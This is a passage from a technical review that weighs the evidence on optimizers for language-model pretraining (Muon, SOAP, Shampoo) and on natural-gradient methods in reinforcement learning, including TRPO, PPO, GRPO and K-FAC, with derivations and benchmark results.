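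AdamW's results on GPT-2 look suspiciously poor. The gap between AdamW and Muon on the smallest model would correspond to more than a threefold difference in computation, according to the relation between loss and computation that Qiu and colleagues cite. None of the studies that focused on careful tuning found a difference nearly that large, so the training recipe was probably a poor fit for AdamW. The differences between Muon and the two Shampoo variants are more informative, and they are small.

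### Very large batches and very large models

In the largest published comparison, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 1 and 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently outperformed AdamW. They still used data efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. A version of SOAP that used KL-Shampoo's estimates did slightly better than Muon.

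The largest models Khona and colleagues trained were mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. The 72-billion-parameter model has 512 experts and uses 6 of them for each token, so with a batch of 100 million tokens, an average expert processes only about 1.2 million, while the layers that all tokens share process the full 100 million. The researchers therefore expect very large batches to cause problems mainly in the shared layers, and optimizers that tolerate such batches to help most there.

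SOAP needed changes to work at this scale because its outdated eigenvectors caused sudden jumps in the loss when batches were very large. Khona and colleagues removed the jumps by updating the eigenvectors at every step and using KL-Shampoo's estimates. SOAP also needs much more memory than AdamW, whereas Muon needs less.

The results make it unlikely that the gains generally disappear above 1 billion parameters, but they do not measure the speedup cleanly. Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the typical size of the updates. Qiu and colleagues argue that this rule is wrong for Muon as networks get wider, so better tuning might change the gap between the optimizers. The clearest advantage also appeared at batch sizes where AdamW is known to do badly, so a developer who can train with smaller batches has less to gain.

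Muon also beat AdamW on much smaller mixtures of experts. In *LoopTitan* (2026), every model trained with both optimizers on 5 billion tokens had a lower loss with Muon. For one of them, Muon lowered the loss by 0.024 bits per byte of text, to 0.974. This reduction is nearly 40 times the typical variation between repeated runs.

Some developers have used Muon for their main models. The first prominent case was Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot AI pretrained it with MuonClip, a variant of Muon, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Wen and colleagues call Kimi K2 a notable exception at a time when few developers had moved away from AdamW.

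The American developer Arcee followed with Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that they trained it with Muon on 17 trillion tokens and also used Muon for two smaller models. Runs like these show that Muon is stable enough for very large models, but measuring its speedup would require a second run of the same size with AdamW.

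### Is the Fisher matrix responsible?

Muon's update uses no estimate of the Fisher matrix, so its gains are not evidence that measuring steps by how much they change the model's probabilities helps. In most of these experiments, Muon did not train the softmax layer either.

SOAP and Shampoo are more closely related to the Fisher matrix, but still only loosely. Qiu and colleagues describe Shampoo's matrices as an approximation of the empirical Fisher, and this resemblance weakens as batches grow. Yet SOAP's advantage over AdamW was clearest with very large batches, so the resemblance is probably not the main reason for that advantage.

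A simpler explanation fits both methods. Khona and colleagues point out that SOAP and Muon both stop a few strong directions in the gradient from dominating the update. This would explain why they reach such similar losses even though only SOAP keeps statistics that resemble the Fisher matrix.

Sophia, an optimizer that divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature for each parameter, is closer to the natural gradient. Its developers reported that it was twice as fast as AdamW, but Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters. They explain that the original software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. Semenov and colleagues found that Sophia became unstable in long runs with small batches, even at reduced learning rates. Sophia uses only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, so these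 results are not strong evidence against methods that use the whole matrix.

The experiment by Abreu and colleagues is therefore the best evidence for Fisher preconditioning in language models. Their method approximates the true natural gradient step for all layers together, including the softmax layer. It needed far fewer steps than SOAP at the same batch size, but only with batches above about 4 million tokens, on models of at most 150 million parameters.

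## How much has it helped deep reinforcement learning?

Deep reinforcement learning has made more use of the natural gradient's limit on each policy change than of its direction. TRPO, introduced in 2015, follows an approximate natural gradient. PPO and its descendant GRPO, now the usual choice for training language models on rewards, take ordinary gradient steps and clip large changes in probability. Few experiments compare the natural gradient with a tuned ordinary gradient or Adam. In the most direct comparison on control tasks, natural gradient approximations often learned faster at first, but none was consistently best by the end. In one comparison on language models, K-FAC was more accurate than AdamW, but the comparison did not measure speed and the training used no rewards.

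### TRPO

Kakade's natural policy gradient is hard to use with a neural network because the Fisher matrix is too large to invert and the method doesn't specify a step size. Step size matters because a bad step worsens both the policy and the data it collects next.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, began with a guarantee. Let L(π_new) be the value the new policy would have if it visited states as often as the old policy does. Its true value is then at least

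L(π_new) − C · (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest advantage of any action, ignoring sign. A policy that maximises this expression is never worse than the old one. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so even a KL divergence of 0.001 lowers the guaranteed value by about 40. Steps chosen this way would be tiny.

Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit δ. They also replaced the largest divergence with the average over visited states, because a limit in every state would create too many constraints. The resulting method, TRPO, solves this problem at each update:

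maximise E[A(s, a) π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)], subject to average KL(π_old‖π_new) ≤ δ

For small steps, this is the problem that defines the natural gradient, with δ setting the length. With v = F⁻¹g, the solution is

θ ← θ + √(2δ / vᵀFv) · v

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how programs do this. They solve Fv = g for v with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of F with vectors, so they never store F. A line search then shortens the step until the measured KL divergence is within the limit.

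A bandit with two actions shows what the line search does. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, the better action has a probability of 0.001, and δ is 0.01. The natural gradient raises the log-odds in proportion to the reward gap, and vᵀFv is the variance of the reward, 0.001. The formula gives a step of 4.5 in the log-odds, which would raise the probability to 0.081 with a true KL divergence of 0.079. This is almost eight times the limit, because the quadratic approximation is poor for such a large step. Halving the step gives a probability of 0.009 and a divergence of 0.006, which is within the limit.

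TRPO's steps are therefore very close in direction to the natural gradient, apart from sampling noise and conjugate gradient error, but their length is set differently. At a constant learning rate, natural gradient steps shrink as the gradient shrinks, whereas TRPO takes the longest step the limit allows.

In the original experiments with simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with a natural policy gradient that used a fixed penalty instead of a KL limit. The natural policy gradient did well on the two easier tasks but did not learn to hop or walk forwards, while TRPO learned all the tasks. Since both methods used the same kind of direction, this is evidence that controlling the step length helps. Two years later, *Trust-PCL* (2017) described TRPO as the state of the art in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the torque on a joint.

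A policy trained on its own samples can still commit too early even when the KL divergence is limited. In *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search*, Pajarinen, Thai and colleagues (2019) showed that standard natural gradient updates can reduce a policy's entropy so early that it stops exploring before it has found a good solution. Their method also limits the entropy lost per update.

### ACKTR

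Conjugate gradients need several extra passes through the network for every update. Wu, Mansimov and colleagues (2017) avoided these passes in ACKTR by using K-FAC. In each layer, the direction v is the K-FAC update B⁻¹MA⁻¹, and the step length is

min(η_max, √(2δ / vᵀF̂v))

where F̂ is the K-FAC approximation of the Fisher matrix and η_max is a ceiling on the learning rate. ACKTR is further from the natural gradient than TRPO, because it inherits K-FAC's errors in both the direction and the estimated KL divergence, and it has no line search to correct them.

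In reinforcement learning, K-FAC can estimate F without the extra labels it has to sample from the model in classification. The actions are already sampled from the policy, so the gradients of their log-probabilities give an unbiased estimate of F.

Wu and colleagues reported that ACKTR needed, on average, a third to half as much experience as earlier actor-critic methods, which train a second network to estimate values. They compared complete algorithms.

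### PPO

PPO, which followed in 2017, does not use the Fisher matrix at all. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents it as a variant of TRPO that replaces the KL constraint with a penalty or with clipping. In the clipped version, let ρ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip holds ρ within the given range and ε is often 0.2. If an action's advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases in its probability once ρ passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases once ρ falls below 0.8. PPO takes several ordinary gradient steps, normally with Adam, on each batch of experience before collecting the next.

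Like the natural gradient in a bandit, PPO changes probabilities multiplicatively. An action's probability can grow by about 20% per batch, whether it is 0.5 or 0.001. If the ratio of new to old probability stays within the limit, raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least 35 batches, and raising it from one in a million takes at least 72. For a starting probability p, the minimum number of batches grows with the logarithm of 1/p, as the natural gradient's time does.

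That resemblance applies only to the upper limit that clipping sets. PPO still takes ordinary gradient steps, so the average push on a rare action is still proportional to its probability, and the policy may not get near the limit. On the first step after new data arrives, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, and the two methods are identical if a program takes only one step per batch.

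Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further, but momentum and updates for other states that share the same weights can still push it past 1.2.

### Implementation details and the order of the methods

Comparisons between published versions of PPO and TRPO are weak evidence for or against the natural gradient. PPO, which does not use the Fisher matrix, soon had a reputation for beating TRPO, which does. *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of PPO's lead to code details, such as how the program scales rewards and lowers the learning rate during training. Asad and colleagues cite that work as showing that such details affect performance more than the choice of algorithm.

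Asad and colleagues used shared code to compare softmax policy mirror ascent with PPO, two versions of TRPO, and MDPO. Softmax policy mirror ascent, described earlier, trains a network to match improved probabilities. MDPO extends the natural policy gradient to networks by fitting the policy to the result of a multiplicative weights update. All methods used the same network designs and the same advantage estimator, and each ran with five random seeds.

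The ranking depended on the task. On Atari video games, softmax policy mirror ascent matched or beat MDPO and did better than the rest. TRPO with its KL limit beat every other method on MuJoCo, a physics simulator with robot-like bodies, but did considerably worse on Atari. Asad and colleagues suspect this is because conjugate gradients work poorly with the convolutional networks used for Atari images, whereas the MuJoCo policies were small two-layer networks.

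Only the Atari results concern softmax policies. These MuJoCo tasks have continuous actions, and their policies use a normal distribution, so TRPO's success on them is little evidence about the small factors that slow learning with a softmax. On Atari, the method closest to the natural gradient did not do well.

The other version of TRPO replaces the KL limit with a penalty, which makes its objective almost the same as mirror ascent's. The main difference is that it uses the ratio of new to old probabilities, while mirror ascent uses the logarithm of that ratio. Yet it did considerably worse than mirror ascent on Atari. If such a small change matters that much, it is hard to attribute differences between these methods to how closely each follows the Fisher geometry.

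None of the Atari or MuJoCo runs used the ordinary policy gradient as a baseline. Asad and colleagues included it on small problems with linear policies, where mirror ascent and MDPO both beat it consistently.

### A test with ordinary gradient and Adam baselines

In *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients*, Huo, Dash and colleagues (2026) changed only how an actor-critic program updates its policy, and tuned the learning rates for each task and method. Most of this literature omits such a comparison. The baselines were the ordinary gradient, Adam, and two approximations of the natural gradient, one using conjugate gradients and the other K-FAC. The K-FAC baseline follows ACKTR but leaves out ACKTR's limit on the step.

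Their own method, SMAC, approximates the Fisher matrix by λI + ℓℓᵀ, where ℓ is the gradient of the log-probability of a sampled action and λ is the damping. The Sherman-Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting such a matrix, gives the update direction

(1/λ) [g − ℓ(ℓᵀg)/(λ + ℓᵀℓ)]

This takes about as much work as an ordinary step. With a single sample, g is the advantage A times ℓ, and the expression reduces to Aℓ/(λ + ℓᵀℓ). This has the same direction as the ordinary gradient and differs only in length.

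To save time, Huo and colleagues used batches of 1,000 actions in the main experiments and replaced ℓ with its average over the batch, which further weakens the link to the Fisher matrix. The gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions, so the batch average is mostly sampling noise. If the samples are independent, the expected outer product of this average with itself is F/1000.

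The table shows average returns at the end of training over five seeds. Higher is better, including for negative numbers.

| Task | Ordinary | Adam | Conjugate gradients | K-FAC | SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −86 | −88 | −93 | −171 | −94 |
| Cartpole | 962 | 990 | 978 | 331 | 973 |
| Pendulum | −2,116 | −5,731 | −190 | −1,161 | −2,226 |
| Half Cheetah | −1,672 | −646 | 1,766 | 513 | 2,936 |
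| Hopper | 181 | 304 | 173 | 305 | 331 |
| Swimmer | 12 | 17 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Walker | 213 | 79 | 230 | 84 | 204 |
| Humanoid | 4,539 | 3,105 | 3,175 | 261 | 4,625 |
| Pusher | −434 | −568 | −441 | −1,086 | −408 |

SMAC had the best average on five of the nine tasks. On Humanoid and Pusher, its lead over the ordinary gradient was smaller than the variation between seeds. On Half Cheetah, the lead was very large, though SMAC's results varied by about 950 between seeds.

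Conjugate gradients, the most faithful approximation to the natural gradient in the table, had mixed results. They did far better than the ordinary gradient on Pendulum and Half Cheetah, about the same on Hopper and Pusher, and worse on Humanoid. K-FAC without a step limit was the worst method on four tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that it depends on safeguards like this one.

Acrobot and Cartpole are the two tasks with a small set of discrete actions, where a softmax is the natural choice of policy. SMAC improved faster at first on both. On Acrobot, it passed a return of −400 after 40,000 time steps, while the ordinary gradient needed 35% more steps and Adam 70% more. On Cartpole, the ordinary gradient needed 62% more steps than SMAC to reach three quarters of the maximum return, and Adam needed 28% more. But SMAC then became unstable for a while, and by the end Adam had slightly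 better average returns on both tasks.

Huo and colleagues tuned SMAC's damping, a setting that the ordinary gradient and Adam do not have. They did not test PPO. They proved that SMAC needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to reach an error of ε, which is no better than the known bounds for the ordinary policy gradient.

### Rewards for language models

A language model is a softmax policy whose actions are tokens. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and in mathematics the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The most common training method is GRPO, which Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, set out in full. It keeps PPO's clipping but does not train a network to estimate values. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and every token in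 an answer gets the same advantage:

(answer's reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. GRPO can also include a penalty on the KL divergence from the model before this training. Unlike TRPO's constraint, which limits each update, this penalty limits the total drift.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards brings GRPO slightly closer to the natural gradient. In a bandit, TRPO's step formula also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. If a whole answer counts as one action and a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.001, the average ordinary gradient for the log-odds of success is p(1 − p), or about 0.001. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation raises it to √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.032. With groups of eight, the average gradient is only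 about 2.6 times the ordinary one, because most groups contain no correct answer and contribute no gradient.

*ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025) describes PPO and GRPO as efficient approximations to the natural policy gradient. This is only loosely true, because neither method computes anything like F⁻¹g, and both take ordinary gradient steps when they use each batch once. The paper proposes two updates that are closer to the natural policy gradient, both computed separately for each layer in a single backward pass.

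The simpler version of ISOPO estimates how much KL divergence each answer's gradient would cause and divides the gradient by the square root of that amount. This equalises the influence of the answers but doesn't change any answer's direction. The second version collects the gradients of log π for m answers as the rows of a matrix J and computes

Jᵀ(JJᵀ + cI)⁻¹A

where A is the vector of advantages and c sets the damping. By a standard matrix identity, this equals (JᵀJ + cI)⁻¹JᵀA, the damped natural gradient for a Fisher matrix estimated from those m answers. It requires inverting only an m by m matrix.

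The evidence for ISOPO is thin. Abrahamsen trained a small language model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with two or three runs per method. The baselines were GRPO and GRPO without clipping. Every method used AdamW, and Abrahamsen reports no tuning of the baselines. The main comparison for the simpler version of ISOPO plots the best score from two ISOPO runs against the best from three runs of each baseline.

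In a control, dividing each answer's gradient by its ordinary length also raised the validation score at step 50, but only the Fisher version reduced how far the model drifted from its starting point.

### Using the Fisher matrix to skip tokens

Melo and colleagues' method, CAPO, uses curvature to decide which data to leave out. It predicts how a proposed update would change the objective and the policy, removes the tokens that contribute most to abrupt changes, and computes the gradient from the rest. It estimates the policy change as ½dᵀFd, the usual approximation to the KL divergence, using only the last layer. CAPO never multiplies the gradient by an inverse Fisher matrix, so it is a safety check on ordinary training.

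On a standard set of mathematics problems, CAPO needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO while rejecting fewer than 8% of tokens. The 30-fold figure compares CAPO at a high learning rate and small batch size with GRPO at its usual, more conservative settings. GRPO's policy collapsed at the settings used for CAPO. Much of the gain therefore comes from CAPO remaining stable at faster settings, and the comparison does not show how large the gap would be if GRPO ran at its own fastest stable settings.

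### K-FAC and AdamW on the same objective

Melo and colleagues thought K-FAC needed too much memory to be feasible for large language models. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, nevertheless used it on models of up to 32 billion parameters. For their 8-billion-parameter model, the running averages of the full K-FAC matrices would take up 87 gigabytes. They kept only 16 blocks along each matrix's diagonal, which reduced the memory for the running averages and inverses together to 11 gigabytes.

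Their training uses no rewards. The model writes an answer, then acts as its own teacher by predicting the same tokens again when given a correct solution. Training moves the model's predictions without the solution towards the teacher's. A penalty discourages them from drifting too far from those of a recent copy of the model.

Jukić and Titov compared K-FAC with AdamW for three training losses, each with three choices of penalty. They trained on one collection of mathematics problems and measured accuracy on four others, averaging three runs. K-FAC was more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points. On held-out problems from the training collection, the two optimisers differed by 0.6 points or less. With the full method, accuracy on the other collections was 60.5% with K-FAC and 56.7% with AdamW. Limiting the size of AdamW's gradients raised its accuracy only to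 57.3%.

This comparison is better controlled than most, but the tuning was uneven. Jukić and Titov chose AdamW's learning rate from five values for the baseline methods and then reused it. They tuned K-FAC's learning rate and damping for the full method, where K-FAC also had its largest lead.

The K-FAC version also differs noticeably from the natural gradient. It builds its matrices from gradients of the training loss instead of gradients for outcomes sampled from the model, damps the two factors separately, and leaves out the output layer that feeds the softmax. Benzing's results suggest that separate damping alone can account for much of K-FAC's advantage.

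The full method, which includes the drift penalty as well as K-FAC, took 1.1 times as long per step as standard self-distillation. The overhead is small because generating answers takes most of the time, and the same should hold for reward training whenever generation dominates. An optimiser that needs more computation is easier to justify there than in pretraining. But all runs had the same number of steps, so the experiment does not show whether K-FAC reaches a given accuracy sooner.

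### What the natural gradient would change in reasoning training

Models trained on rewards often write longer and longer answers. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, found this even when longer answers to the same question were, on average, less likely to be correct. They attribute it to the ordinary gradient's bias towards directions in which the policy is most sensitive.

For small steps, each direction vₖ in which the Fisher matrix has eigenvalue μₖ contributes separately to the change in length. Let zₖ measure how strongly the logarithm of answer length is related to movement in that direction, and rₖ how strongly the reward is. The logarithm of the length then changes at the rates

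ordinary gradient: Σ μₖzₖrₖ

natural gradient: Σ zₖrₖ

Lin and colleagues derive the rate for the ordinary gradient. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ cancels μₖ, which gives the natural gradient's rate. In Qwen3-0.6B, the largest eigenvalue was 10 to 100 times the typical eigenvalue, and its direction favoured longer reasoning. Under the ordinary gradient, this direction outweighed many others that favoured shorter answers. The formula predicted whether GRPO would lengthen or shorten answers in all three settings they tested, including one with a 32-token limit, where answers became shorter.

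Lin and colleagues then calculated the effect of taking the first step with a damped natural gradient, at the same KL divergence as the ordinary step. This would have removed 85 to 87% of the predicted growth in length and kept 87 to 96% of the predicted gain in accuracy.

Full training runs were less favourable. Slightly reducing movement along the six most sensitive directions shortened answers with little loss of accuracy, but a strong reduction lowered accuracy a lot, because those directions encode useful behaviour that the model already has. Moving the weights along the most sensitive direction, with no reward training, raised accuracy on held-out problems by 13.8 percentage points and made answers 4.2 times as long. In 40 steps of GRPO, the six directions accounted for about 60% of the gain in accuracy.

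The ordinary gradient's bias towards directions to which the policy is already highly sensitive is therefore partly helpful early in reasoning training, because much of the improvement lies in those directions. The natural gradient would shrink them relative to the rest. It helps in a bandit with a rare best action, where the policy is insensitive to the useful direction and the natural gradient enlarges it. Lin and colleagues explain what each gradient favours, but they trained with AdamW and did not compare tuned optimisers, so they did not measure which gradient trains a better model.
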